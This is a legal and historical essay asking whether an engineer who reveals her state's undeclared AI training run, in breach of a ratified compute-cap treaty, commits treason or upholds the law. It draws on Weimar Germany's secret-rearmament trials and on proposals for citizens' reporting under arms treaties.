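# Whether exposing one's own state's breach of a ratified AI treaty is treason or compliance

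## Ratification, treason and the missing AI treaty

International law holds a state to the treaties it has ratified, while national law punishes people who reveal the state's secrets. An insider who exposes a secret treaty breach can therefore look like a traitor under national law and like someone enforcing the country's own commitment under international law. An insider here is a person whose work gives access to a secret programme, whether as an official, a soldier, a contractor or a laboratory employee. Governments and courts have faced this problem in arms control for about a century, and it has returned with proposals for a treaty to limit the development of artificial intelligence. The drafters of such a treaty count partly on insiders to report violations, because satellites can show where a data centre is but not what its chips are computing.

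### An engineer and an undeclared training run

Suppose a state has ratified a treaty capping the size of AI training runs, and an engineer in one of its laboratories finds a run above the cap that the state has not declared. The cap could be 10^24 FLOP, the limit proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI is an American nonprofit whose researchers expect AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if it is built with present methods.

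A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. Training a model takes an enormous number of these operations, and the cap applies to the total over the whole run, regardless of how fast the chips work. The cap of 10^24, a million billion billion, is not high by recent standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft includes an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. The engineer's discovery would therefore look like ordinary work from a few years earlier, and it is a violation only because of the treaty.

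Suppose the engineer sees from the job records that 4,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft takes as its unit of computing capacity, ran for two weeks. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps half of that in practice. Two weeks is about 1.2 million seconds, so the total is

4,000 × (5 × 10^14) × (1.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP,

or more than twice the cap. The cluster is probably a violation in its own right, since the draft would oblige states to move any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. (Sixteen H100s at the same speed would need about four years to reach the cap.)

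An insider in this position might mistake an authorised run for a breach. The draft would let the treaty body, the international organisation that checks compliance, authorise some specialised runs, for instance for narrow medical purposes, and an engineer with access to only part of a programme might never see the permit. Suppose, then, that she has also read messages in which her superiors agree to hide the run from the inspectors. Suppose too that she is right about the facts and that her superiors have classified them.

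She could tell a national overseer, the press, the treaty body, or a rival government directly. The overseer could be an inspector general, a parliamentary committee, or the domestic agency that MIRI's draft would require each state to put in charge of its research restrictions. The treaty body, called the Coalition Technical Body in the draft, would run confidential channels for whistleblowers.

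Reporting to the treaty body may in practice be close to reporting to the rival state. The draft places the Coalition Technical Body under an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so an American or Chinese engineer who reported to it would be informing an organisation that the rival helps govern. According to MIRI's summary of the enforcement article, states with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could respond with sanctions and, in the extreme case, a targeted cyber or military attack on the facility. A truthful report could therefore lead, at least in principle, to a foreign strike on the engineer's own country, a risk that anyone calling her conduct mere compliance has to address.

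### What ratification commits a state to

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 codifies the general rules on how states make, perform and end treaties. Signature usually comes first and commits a state to relatively little. Under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. By ratifying, the state gives its final consent to the treaty's obligations. The government normally deposits a formal document, and in many countries it may do so only after the legislature has approved. A state that has ratified does not owe full performance until the treaty is in force, and many treaties take effect only once a minimum number of states have ratified.

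Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges each party to perform it in good faith, and failure to do so is a breach. Under Article 60, a material breach allows the other parties to suspend or terminate the treaty, under conditions that vary with the number of parties. Material breaches include violations of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty's purpose is to cap training, a concealed run at twice the cap would almost certainly qualify.

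Article 27 matters most for the engineer because it bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If the other parties protest about the run, her government cannot reply that its secrecy statute forbade it to declare the facility, or that parliament never passed the implementing bill. The one exception, in Article 46, applies only when a state's consent manifestly violated a fundamental rule about who may conclude treaties, so it does not cover a treaty that went through the proper procedure.

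Article 27 governs what one state may say to another. It does not repeal the secrecy statute or provide a defence to a person on trial under it, so the engineer may still have broken a valid law. A state can be in breach of the treaty while its courts correctly convict, under domestic law, the person who revealed the breach.

A separate doctrine determines whether the treaty has any force inside the country. Under dualism, of which Britain is the usual example, a treaty binds the state, but it binds people within the state only if domestic legislation gives it that effect. Under monism, which the Netherlands comes close to, a ratified treaty is part of domestic law without further legislation. Many countries mix the two. Monism gives the engineer only limited help. A court must still find the provision precise enough to apply directly, and a clause under which "each party" shall not exceed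 10^24 FLOP is addressed to governments. Even if a court applies the clause, it makes the training run unlawful but does not settle whether the disclosure is lawful. That depends on whether the treaty or a statute protects people who report, or on whether national law denies protection to illegal secrets, meaning those whose content is itself a breach of law.

### Treason and the lesser offences

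People who expose state secrets are seldom charged with treason, though politicians and newspapers often use the word. Treason is the crime of betraying one's own state, and some countries define it very narrowly. The United States Constitution limits it to levying war against the country or adhering to its enemies, giving them aid and comfort, and requires two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court for a conviction. American lawyers generally take "enemies" to mean those in open hostilities with the United States, which excludes a rival in peacetime. Other countries define the crime broadly enough to cover disclosing secrets. In 1988 an Israeli court convicted Mordechai Vanunu, a former nuclear technician, of treason and espionage for describing Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper.

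Espionage usually means gathering or delivering secrets for a foreign power. A person with access to protected information commits unauthorised disclosure by passing it to someone not entitled to have it, whether or not a foreign power is involved. The American terminology is confusing because the Espionage Act of 1917 contains both offences, so a person who has spoken only to journalists may face charges under it.

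People accused of treason can be charged with other crimes. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 over the passing of atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, after charging them with conspiracy to commit espionage rather than treason. In June 2013 John Boehner, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, called Edward Snowden a traitor for giving journalists documents on American surveillance. That month prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property and two disclosure offences under the Espionage Act.

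Which offence, if any, the engineer commits depends heavily on who receives her report. If she were American, reporting to an authorised overseer through the proper channel would normally be no crime. Reporting to a newspaper would expose her to a disclosure charge, and reporting to a rival government would expose her to an espionage charge. A report to the treaty body is harder to classify. The American espionage statute covers delivery to any citizen of a foreign country, which would include most international inspectors. But prosecutors would also have to prove that she intended the information to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, or had reason to believe that it would.

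None of this settles what she has done in a wider sense, on which there are four main positions. The first is that she has betrayed her country, because the government, not a single employee, has the right to decide when to reveal state secrets, however discreditable they are. The second is that she has carried out the country's law, since the state bound itself by ratifying the treaty and she is only holding it to that commitment. The third is that she has a duty to humanity that overrides national law and that no government can cancel. The fourth is that she has served the country against its government, because her loyalty belongs to the constitution and the people, and the officials who secretly broke the treaty betrayed both. These positions are not strictly exclusive, since a judge might think her guilty of the offence and still think she did her country a service.

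### AI treaties and accords in late 2026

The engineer's treaty does not exist. Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for it, and the agreements states have made are much weaker.

The nearest thing to a binding instrument is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 but is not in force. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). By late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including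 the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China, and showed no ratification besides the EU's. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's list for November, as it stood on the 26th, adds no others, which leaves the convention with two ratifications, only one of them by a member state.

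Entry into force would do little to help the engineer. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on computing power. Article 3 does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An undeclared training run in a government laboratory could fall under all three exclusions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the security clause as a "blanket exemption" that applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the work. This is slightly too strong, because the clause presupposes that the exempt activities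 respect international law, including human rights law. But the convention has no inspectorate to check this, and under Article 24 the parties report on their own conduct.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No foreign state is a party to the accord, so it is not a treaty. An employee who revealed that her firm had ignored it would not have exposed a breach of international law by the United States.

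The United States and China are discussing AI, including some limits on it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on television afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account is vaguer. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The Vienna Convention applies to written agreements between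 states, and one side's spoken description of an understanding is not a text that both could ratify, let alone verify.

Opinion is divided on whether to go further. On 12 November the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that calls, among other things, for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The resolution does not oblige any government to negotiate one. A week later Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

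As of late November 2026, no state is known to have ratified a treaty that sets verified limits on AI development. Evidence on how courts, governments and the public would treat the engineer must therefore come mainly from older arms treaties that states broke in secret and from prosecutions over other kinds of state secrets.

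## The case that it is treason: Germany's secret-rearmament trials

The closest precedent for the engineer's case comes from Germany between the world wars, when journalists revealed that the army was secretly breaking the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles. Courts convicted several of them of treason or of betraying military secrets. In these trials the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court, developed a full defence of the view that exposing such a breach betrays the country. The defendants were reporters and editors rather than insiders, but the court relied on duties it thought every citizen owed, so its argument would apply at least as strongly to an engineer who had promised to keep secrets.

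### Versailles and the German secrecy laws

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany ratified after its defeat in the First World War, limited the army to 100,000 men (Article 160) and banned paramilitary organisations (Article 177) and an air force (Article 198). Tscheu (2026) reports in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* that the army, the Reichswehr, soon began to evade these limits, sometimes with and sometimes without the cabinet's knowledge. Civilian support for the evasion grew during the 1920s, partly because the other European states had not disarmed as the treaty envisaged. Paul Levi, a Social Democrat who defended journalists in one of the trials, said in 1928 that nobody in his party's parliamentary group seriously opposed the illegal rearmament.

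Two laws from the Kaiser's time covered disclosures. Section 92 of the Criminal Code punished anyone who published news knowing that "the good of the Reich" required keeping it secret from another government. The Espionage Act of 1914 punished the betrayal of military secrets. Sentences ranged from six months in a fortress, a mild confinement that political offenders regarded as almost honourable, to fifteen years in a *Zuchthaus*, a harsh prison.

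No statute defined the good of the Reich. The Reichsgericht had ruled in 1884 that it was a question of fact that depended on the political situation at the time. In the Weimar trials, the judges therefore asked the Foreign Office whether a report would harm Germany abroad, and asked the Defence Ministry only whether the report was true.

### The four trials

The first trial took place in Munich in 1922, before a People's Court, a special tribunal that Bavaria had created in 1919 to sentence putschists quickly. The defendant, Felix Fechenbach, had been secretary to Kurt Eisner, the socialist who became Bavaria's first republican leader. Prosecutors accused him of telling foreign newspapers and the Berlin branch of a London news agency about paramilitary organisations, and the court gave him five years in prison for this under Section 92. A more serious part of the case concerned leaked documents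 on Germany's responsibility for the war. The expert witness, the conservative historian Friedrich Thimme, thought some of the reports on paramilitaries had helped the Reich, because they exposed groups that wanted to detach Bavaria with French support. The presiding judge disregarded this and later claimed to have agreed with Thimme. Bavaria eventually pardoned Fechenbach under pressure from the national government, but it tied his pardon to one for Adolf Hitler.

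Fechenbach's conviction is poor evidence for the treason view, since the judge was plainly hostile to him and to Eisner. The Reichsgericht heard its own first case in August 1923, at a much more dangerous time. French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, on 11 January, after Germany fell behind on reparations. On 27 January Walter Oehme reported in a newsletter with some foreign subscribers that nationalist groups were recruiting and expected war, and that some army commands seemed to be making preparations without the government's knowledge. In February he told the same London agency about a secret meeting at which the chancellor, the head of the army and the leaders of Prussia had discussed a self-defence organisation on the eastern border. The judges declared his reports untrue, although the Reich and Prussia had made a secret agreement about border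 units that January. They heard the case behind closed doors and sentenced him to a year in prison for attempted treason and the attempted betrayal of military secrets.

The third case arose from an army exercise on 31 March 1925, when a pontoon ferry sank in the river Weser and eighty soldiers drowned. Berthold Jacob wrote in *Das Andere Deutschland*, a pacifist newspaper edited by Friedrich Küster, that many of the dead were temporary volunteers whom the army was training to get round the limit of 100,000 men. In March 1928 the Reichsgericht found that this was false but that both men had believed it. It still convicted them of attempted treason, reasoning that even a false report could give the former enemies material for accusing Germany of breaking the treaty. It sentenced them to nine months in a fortress, but neither man served the sentence because the Reichstag, the national parliament,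 passed an amnesty that summer.

The trial of Carl von Ossietzky and Walter Kreiser is by far the best known, and it comes closest to the engineer's situation because their report was largely accurate. Ossietzky edited *Die Weltbühne*, a small political weekly in Berlin. On 12 March 1929 it published an article on secret military aviation that Kreiser had written under a pseudonym. It claimed that a coastal-flight department of the airline Lufthansa was a disguised naval unit and that the army had an equivalent, formerly called "Department M", at a Berlin airfield. He said that each had thirty to forty aircraft and that not all of them were always in Germany. Experts confirmed under oath that both units were camouflaged military establishments, and on 23 November 1931 the Reichsgericht sentenced each man to eighteen months in an ordinary prison for betraying military secrets. Germany's Federal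 Court of Justice summarises the judgment in its later decision on the case (BGH 1992).

### The Reichsgericht's reasoning

The Reichsgericht stated its doctrine most fully in *Landesverratsvorschriften und Vertrag von Versailles* (1929), the printed reasons for its judgment against Küster and Jacob. The court begins by conceding that a statute of July 1919 had made the Treaty of Versailles part of German law, and that the Weimar constitution gave the treaty precedence even over its own provisions. The defence argued that pointing out a breach of the treaty therefore meant pointing out a breach of German law, which could never be treason.

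The judges replied that older German laws stayed in force unless the treaty contradicted them, and that no article of the treaty repealed or restricted Section 92. They thought a state could not give up the right to protect its secrets, just as it could not give up the right to defend itself. Germany's former enemies seemed to agree. In the 1926 Koblenz Agreement on offences committed during the occupation of the Rhineland, they had expressly recognised that the German provisions on treason and espionage still applied.

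The defence also invoked *pacta sunt servanda*, the principle that states must keep their treaties in good faith. The court held that this principle bound only the states that had concluded the treaty, so a citizen did not breach it by keeping quiet about a violation or fulfil it by revealing one. A ruling of April 1929, printed as *Spionagegesetz* (1931), extended the point to military secrets. The judges held that what the country must hide for its defence does not depend on Versailles, and that the treaty gives no individual German the right to report violations to a foreign government. The treaty's incorporation into domestic law therefore did little to help the defendants.

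The dispute about Versailles raised the more general question of whether a state can have a legitimate interest in hiding its own lawbreaking. The defence said it could not, because the good of the state is set out in its laws and consists in carrying them out. The Reichsgericht rejected this, particularly for foreign affairs. It reasoned that an illegal border force might be the only thing deterring an invasion, and the good of the state would then conflict with its law. In such cases, judges had to decide, conscientiously and without party bias, which interest needed protection more.

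The court held that each citizen owes loyalty to his own state, whose good is "his highest commandment", and that the interests of a foreign country do not count against it. When the defence appealed to natural law, the judges answered that natural law includes this duty of loyalty. In their view, a citizen who wants the law enforced must go to the domestic authorities responsible for enforcing it, and may never denounce the state to a foreign government. The court therefore criticised Küster and Jacob for publishing before they had told any official. The requirement to report domestically is an attractive part of the argument, since such a report can in principle end a breach without giving information to a rival.

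The judgment against Oehme gives the practical reason for the rule. With French troops already in the Ruhr, the judges wrote, news of war fever in Germany gave France and its allies an incentive to punish "real or alleged violations" of the treaty by force. Oehme had described the government as trying to restrain the nationalists, but this did not help him, because a government too weak to control them would not reassure anyone abroad. The judges compared such a reporter to someone who "leads the enemy into the country" and brings oppression on his fellow citizens.

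The occupation of the Ruhr is weaker evidence than the court supposed, because it began sixteen days before Oehme's article appeared and was a response to unpaid reparations, not hidden weapons. In 1928 the judges pointed to an Allied note of June 1925, which accused Germany of failing to disarm and postponed the evacuation of the Cologne zone, but they did not believe that the articles by Küster and Jacob had influenced it. They required only that a foreign power might use the information. Kreiser's case later showed that this was plausible. He fled to France after his conviction, and reports of the secret trial appeared in the newspaper *L'Écho de Paris* shortly before and during the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, where Germany was hoping for concessions.

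### The ordinances of 1926

By the time Kreiser wrote his article, German criminal law prohibited some of what he described. Two ordinances of 13 July 1926 made it an offence to build aircraft for military purposes and to give military flight training that Versailles did not permit. The maximum penalty was three months in prison. These ordinances applied to individuals in Germany, even if treaties themselves bind only states.

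They did not save Ossietzky. His daughter's lawyers later complained that the written judgment had not discussed them. The BGH refers, however, to shorthand notes that Ossietzky's counsel took while the judges gave their reasons orally. According to these notes, the judges thought that a necessity above the statutes could justify the army command in building an air force for national defence. The people who built the aircraft therefore risked at most three months and had an excuse, while the editor who wrote about them received eighteen months. The case suggests that the doctrine never really rested on the separation between international and domestic law, because the court still put the state's military interest first when a domestic statute also forbade the conduct.

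### Ebermayer, Radbruch and other critics

One of the best replies came from Ludwig Ebermayer, who as chief Reich prosecutor was in charge of prosecuting treason. In April 1922 he gave an opinion on a case about secret arms depots. He thought Germany's real interest was to fulfil the treaty as completely as it could and to admit where it had not yet succeeded. If the government could show it had done its duty, it could calmly answer any Allied complaint about a hidden depot. Prosecuting the person who revealed the depot would be far more damaging, because it would suggest the government wanted the depot hidden. The judge in Fechenbach's case quoted this opinion in altered form, as if Ebermayer had said that press reports of illegal rearmament were always treason.

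The Weltbühne trial proved Ebermayer right. The *New York Evening Post* wrote that by convicting the two men, the court had "effectively confirmed the accusation" that civil aviation was being used to circumvent Versailles. The Foreign Office tried to limit the damage by wrongly claiming that the convictions were only for attempted treason.

But Ebermayer's opinion would not necessarily protect the engineer. He was thinking of violations by subordinates or private groups that the government was trying to stop, and he accepted that a disclosure could be criminal if it implied that the German authorities favoured or tolerated the violation. The engineer has found messages in which her superiors agree to deceive the inspectors. Ebermayer's exemption covers her if they are laboratory managers acting on their own, but not if they are acting for the government. His rule thus protects people who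 reveal minor breaches but not those who reveal deliberate official ones. He also applied it inconsistently. He appeared in person for the prosecution against Oehme, even though Oehme had described a government struggling to control its own army. In a legal commentary of 1925 he returned to his earlier view.

Hermann Kantorowicz and Gustav Radbruch, two prominent legal scholars, went further in articles for *Die Justiz*, a journal of republican lawyers. The BGH cites both men as authorities against the then-prevailing opinion that an unlawful matter remained secret if its disclosure might lead other states to take measures that weakened Germany's defences. Tscheu notes that Radbruch, who had been justice minister, also argued that a person who breaks the law out of conviction is "neither in need of reform nor deserving of retribution". This argument concerns punishment, so a court could accept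 it and still hold that a crime had taken place.

If an illegal act can never be a protected secret, a government cannot escape the law by classifying its own violations. But the harm from a disclosure may fall on people who had no part in the breach. The inhabitants of the Ruhr did not decide to rearm the Reichswehr, and a foreign army would not have treated them more gently because the information that brought it there was true. The Reichsgericht was right that this harm deserves some weight, but it is less clear that a court should let possible harm outweigh a proven violation.

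Critics of the trials also relied on Article 4 of the Weimar constitution, which made the generally recognised rules of international law a binding part of German law. The duty to keep treaties is one of these rules, and Ossietzky's daughter later argued that the judges should therefore have read the Espionage Act in line with it and refused to recognise a systematic breach of Versailles as a secret. The court had answered in 1928 that no recognised rule entitled a citizen to inform a foreign government of unlawful conditions at home. This was probably correct under international law at the time, but it does not fully answer the objection, because Article 4 could limit what the state was allowed to treat as secret without giving any citizen a personal right under international law. Walther Schücking, who became the first German judge at the Permanent Court of International Justice, went further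 and told the court in an expert opinion that Versailles took precedence over German criminal law. Most German jurists disagreed with him.

It was also doubtful whether a loyal citizen could rely on the domestic authorities he was supposed to turn to. Counsel for Küster and Jacob said that the Defence Ministry never responded to reports of illegal rearmament. Wilhelm Groener, the defence minister in 1928, acknowledged that in the mid-1920s the ministry and the troops had worked against each other, so that it was unclear where a complaint should go. The judges considered this irrelevant because the two men had not tried to complain. Kreiser's article raised a harder case. A Social Democratic deputy named Krüger had asked about military spending on aviation, and Kreiser alleged that Groener had moved and renamed Department M so that it would not come to light if Krüger asked again. The judges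 found that the move and the new name were meant as camouflage. If Kreiser was right that they were meant to keep the department from Krüger, officials were hiding the programme from parliament, one of the institutions that the court expected citizens to rely on.

In a passage quoted by Walter (1969), in *Aus der Chronik des Nobelpreises für Carl von Ossietzky*, Ossietzky wrote that foreign countries already knew every so-called military secret and that the ministry's real concern was to hide them from the German taxpayer. Hilde Walter, who had worked for him at the *Weltbühne*, adds that the facts had been in the printed minutes of the Reichstag's budget committee for a year before the article appeared. She is partly right, but the Reichsgericht considered the minutes and based the conviction on details they did not include, such as the move, the new name and the number of aircraft.

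### The Foreign Office and the eleven convictions

Tscheu shows from ministerial and court records that the treason cases fit badly with the view that Weimar's judges sided with the army against the republic, although historians have often cited them as evidence for it. She does not deny that the judiciary was often biased. By Mathias Hanten's count, the Reichsgericht convicted journalists of treason in only eleven cases, and most of those convicted had communist rather than pacifist connections. None of them went to a *Zuchthaus*. Contemporary critics who spoke of more than 600 convictions in a single year had mistaken pending cases for verdicts. Prosecutors had to open a file whenever anyone made a complaint, and they dropped most of these cases.

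They often did so because the Foreign Office asked them to. Under Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister from 1923 to 1929, it was pursuing reconciliation with France and feared that public trials would spoil the negotiations. In 1925 the ministries agreed to suspend all pending cases until Germany had signed the Locarno Treaties with its western neighbours. The case against Küster and Jacob was on hold for more than a year for this reason and resumed only under a new chief prosecutor. Internal Defence Ministry records from 1928 confirm that until then no case against a pacifist writer had gone to trial against the Foreign Office's wishes. The Foreign Office's influence declined after Stresemann's death. In 1931 it was reluctant even to send a witness to Ossietzky's trial, and the judges explicitly preferred the army's assessment to the Foreign Office's.

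The Foreign Office thought the journalists could do harm, even though its officials assumed that the Allied governments already knew about most of the rearmament and to some extent tolerated it. The officials worried more that voters in France and Belgium might press their governments to stop making concessions. Stresemann complained in 1927 that German pacifists were in effect urging the French to stay in the Rhineland while he was negotiating its evacuation.

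These findings make the treason argument more respectable in one way, because for most of the period the judges were deferring to republican governments, and to a ministry that wanted peace with France, rather than to disloyal generals. A defender of the court can argue that elected governments are better placed than journalists to decide what the country can safely reveal.

The trials also expose a serious weakness. If the good of the Reich is whatever current foreign policy requires, nobody can know in advance whether a disclosure is treason. Ebermayer would have tolerated reports like Oehme's in 1922, Oehme went to prison for them in 1923, and by 1925 the government preferred not to prosecute such cases. The judges also chose their experts mainly from the government's nominees, so the government, a party to the dispute, had a large say in whether its own secret deserved protection. The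 cabinets whose judgment the court respected generally feared that the trials would harm Germany more than the articles had.

### The refusal to reopen the case

Ossietzky could have fled, as Kreiser did, but he went to prison in May 1932. He explained that he would be most inconvenient to the authorities as a prisoner, and that he was not going out of loyalty. An amnesty freed him that December. Police arrested him again on 28 February 1933, the morning after the Reichstag fire, and the Nazi government held him in concentration camps. In November 1936 he received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935. He died in May 1938 from the effects of his mistreatment.

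The man the Reichsgericht convicted of betraying his country is now a hero in Germany, and many people regard the 1931 judgment as a disgrace. His reputation owes much to his opposition to Hitler, so it does not by itself refute the judges. It does suggest that a conviction for betraying the state need not determine how the country later remembers the person.

His daughter, Rosalinde Ossietzky-Palm, asked the courts around 1990 to reopen the case and acquit him. The request came after reunification, when many Germans hoped the courts would deal with the injustices of earlier regimes (Tscheu, 2024, *Publizistischer Landesverrat in der Weimarer Republik*). A Berlin court rejected her request in July 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice dismissed her appeal on 3 December 1992.

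The reasons were mostly procedural. German law allows a court to reopen a final judgment when new facts or evidence undermine it, but not because the court made a mistake about the law, even a serious one. Ossietzky-Palm therefore had to show that the particular details behind the conviction were false or that foreign governments already knew them. Her two historical experts could show only that the Allies had known about German violations in general. The one relevant French intelligence report they could point to was dated 18 March 1929, six days after the article.

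She also accused the judges of deliberately perverting the law. The BGH ruled that she had raised this too late, and added that it would have failed anyway, because under the legal understanding of the time the view that an illegal act could remain a secret was "not entirely untenable". This meant only that the judges of 1931 had not knowingly misapplied the law, though it has sometimes sounded like approval. The court said expressly that the procedure prevented it from reviewing the old doctrine. The legislature had already abandoned that doctrine in 1968, when it provided that arms-treaty violations hidden from Germany's treaty partners are not state secrets.

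### The argument outside Weimar

Versailles was an unusually favourable case for the treason argument, because Germany had ratified the treaty under an Allied threat to resume the war. Politicians of nearly every party could regard evading it as a kind of national self-defence. A government that freely negotiated and ratified an AI treaty would find it harder to claim that breaking it served the good of the country.

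The argument holds in such a case only if the insider cannot know all the relevant facts. Küster and Jacob did not know them, since they relied on hearsay and were wrong about who had drowned. The engineer knows more than they did, and the messages she has read give her good reason to believe that there is a breach. But ministers may have discovered the run and be about to shut it down without her knowledge, which a domestic overseer could check. She also cannot judge well how other states would react to the news, so the Reichsgericht's warning still has some force here. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the reaction could include an attack on the facility, which is a more direct danger than any that Oehme's newsletter created.

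The argument is also much stronger if the rival may be cheating too. Suppose the engineer's government has intelligence of an equally large undeclared run on the other side. If she reported only the run she knows about, she would expose her own country to sanctions and leave the rival's programme untouched. The government's lawful course would be to notify the other parties of the rival's breach and seek to suspend the treaty. If it breaks the treaty in secret instead, it may be protecting its intelligence sources, or it may have no evidence against the rival at all. The engineer will rarely be able to tell which, and a court that followed the Reichsgericht's practice would have to rely largely on experts proposed by the government that had hidden the run.

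## The case that it is compliance: treaties that make reporting a citizen's duty

Counsel for Küster and Jacob argued that anyone who points out a breach of a ratified treaty is pointing out a breach of the country's own law. Their argument can be developed further. A state decides to ratify a treaty through its own constitutional procedure, often with a vote in the legislature. Officials who secretly break the treaty depart from that decision without the authority to change it, so a person who reports them upholds what the country has decided.

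The argument holds even if the present government dislikes a treaty that an earlier one ratified. Most arms treaties allow a state to withdraw by giving notice, but the government then has to answer to parliament and the other parties. A government that cheats in secret avoids this while still benefiting from the other parties' restraint.

The last step is the weakest because, as the Reichsgericht held, a treaty can be part of a country's law without entitling any citizen to inform a foreign government. Similarly, a company that promises a supplier not to use a certain process has not authorised its employees to send the supplier company files. Since the 1950s a few lawyers and scientists have tried to fix this by writing citizens' authorisation to report into the treaty itself.

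### Bohn, Clark and Sohn, Szilard and Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, gave the idea its present name. His *Societal Verification* (1993) defines the term as monitoring compliance through the whole community, or broad groups of it, rather than through instruments and specialist inspectors. Its main form is citizen's reporting, in which people tell an international authority about violations in their own country. Rotblat thought that technical methods that were 90 to 95 per cent effective were good enough for other weapons, but that a ban on nuclear weapons needed close to 100 per cent, because a state that hid even a few could blackmail other states.

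*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop, traces the idea back to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, another Manhattan Project physicist. Detailed legal proposals followed around 1960, when governments were debating general disarmament at the United Nations.

Lewis Bohn, who had first written on the subject for the RAND Corporation, proposed using criminal law. In a passage that Rotblat quotes, he argued that an arms-control agreement should oblige every government to make it a domestic crime to violate the agreement or to keep information about a violation secret from the control agency. Governments would also have to publicise these laws at home, and failure to do so would count as a major violation.

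Under Bohn's law the engineer would commit a crime by staying silent. Prosecutors would probably enforce it against few people while the cheating government was in power, since they would answer to that government. The law would be more useful as a defence. If she were charged under another statute for speaking, she could tell the court that she had no lawful way to keep the secret.

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, included the duty to report in their proposed revision of the United Nations Charter. Anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report all such information" to a UN inspection service. No nation could penalise the person "directly or indirectly" for reporting, and the General Assembly would make rules on rewards and on asylum for informants and their families. Because the Charter would impose the duty, a national parliament would mainly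 have to exempt such reports from its secrecy laws and would not need to create a new offence.

Szilard's own later proposal required the least legislation. In *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a work of fiction, he suggested that the accused government pay the informant a tax-free award of one million dollars, more than ten million in today's money. The informant would have to return it if the information proved false. At least in Rotblat's summary, Szilard did not explain why a government intent on cheating would pay.

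Rotblat wanted reporting to be both a right and a civic duty, written into national law because a specific clause of the treaty required it. He concluded that telling an international body about sensitive security matters would then no longer be "an act of treason" and would become part of the country's law. He did not expect legislatures to find this very difficult, since they would only be underwriting an agreement that the government had made on their citizens' behalf. To those who thought it infringed sovereignty, he replied that every treaty does so to some extent, and that even the House of Commons had accepted the precedence of European Community law. (Britain has since left the European Union by giving formal notice, which is how a state lawfully takes back such a concession.)

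Rotblat's conclusion about treason is correct almost by definition, because a parliament decides what treason is and can exempt a class of reports. The hard part is persuading parliaments to exempt the reports and people to make them. Rotblat admitted that reporting on one's own government goes against traditional loyalties, but a 1958 poll encouraged him, and he hoped that a wider "loyalty to mankind" would develop. He also wanted associations of scientists to keep registers of their colleagues and notice when an expert changed jobs or stopped publishing. He thought they could do this without appearing to spy on one another, which seems optimistic.

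### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention put these proposals into something like treaty form. Non-governmental lawyers, scientists and doctors drafted it, and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted it to the General Assembly. Under Article VII of the version that the United Nations (2008) circulated, persons "shall report any violations of this Convention to the Agency", the proposed treaty body, and this responsibility overrides secrecy obligations under national security laws or employment contracts.

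This wording would limit the secrecy laws and provide a legal basis for informing someone abroad, neither of which the Reichsgericht could find in the Treaty of Versailles. Article V would still let states protect confidential information unrelated to the convention.

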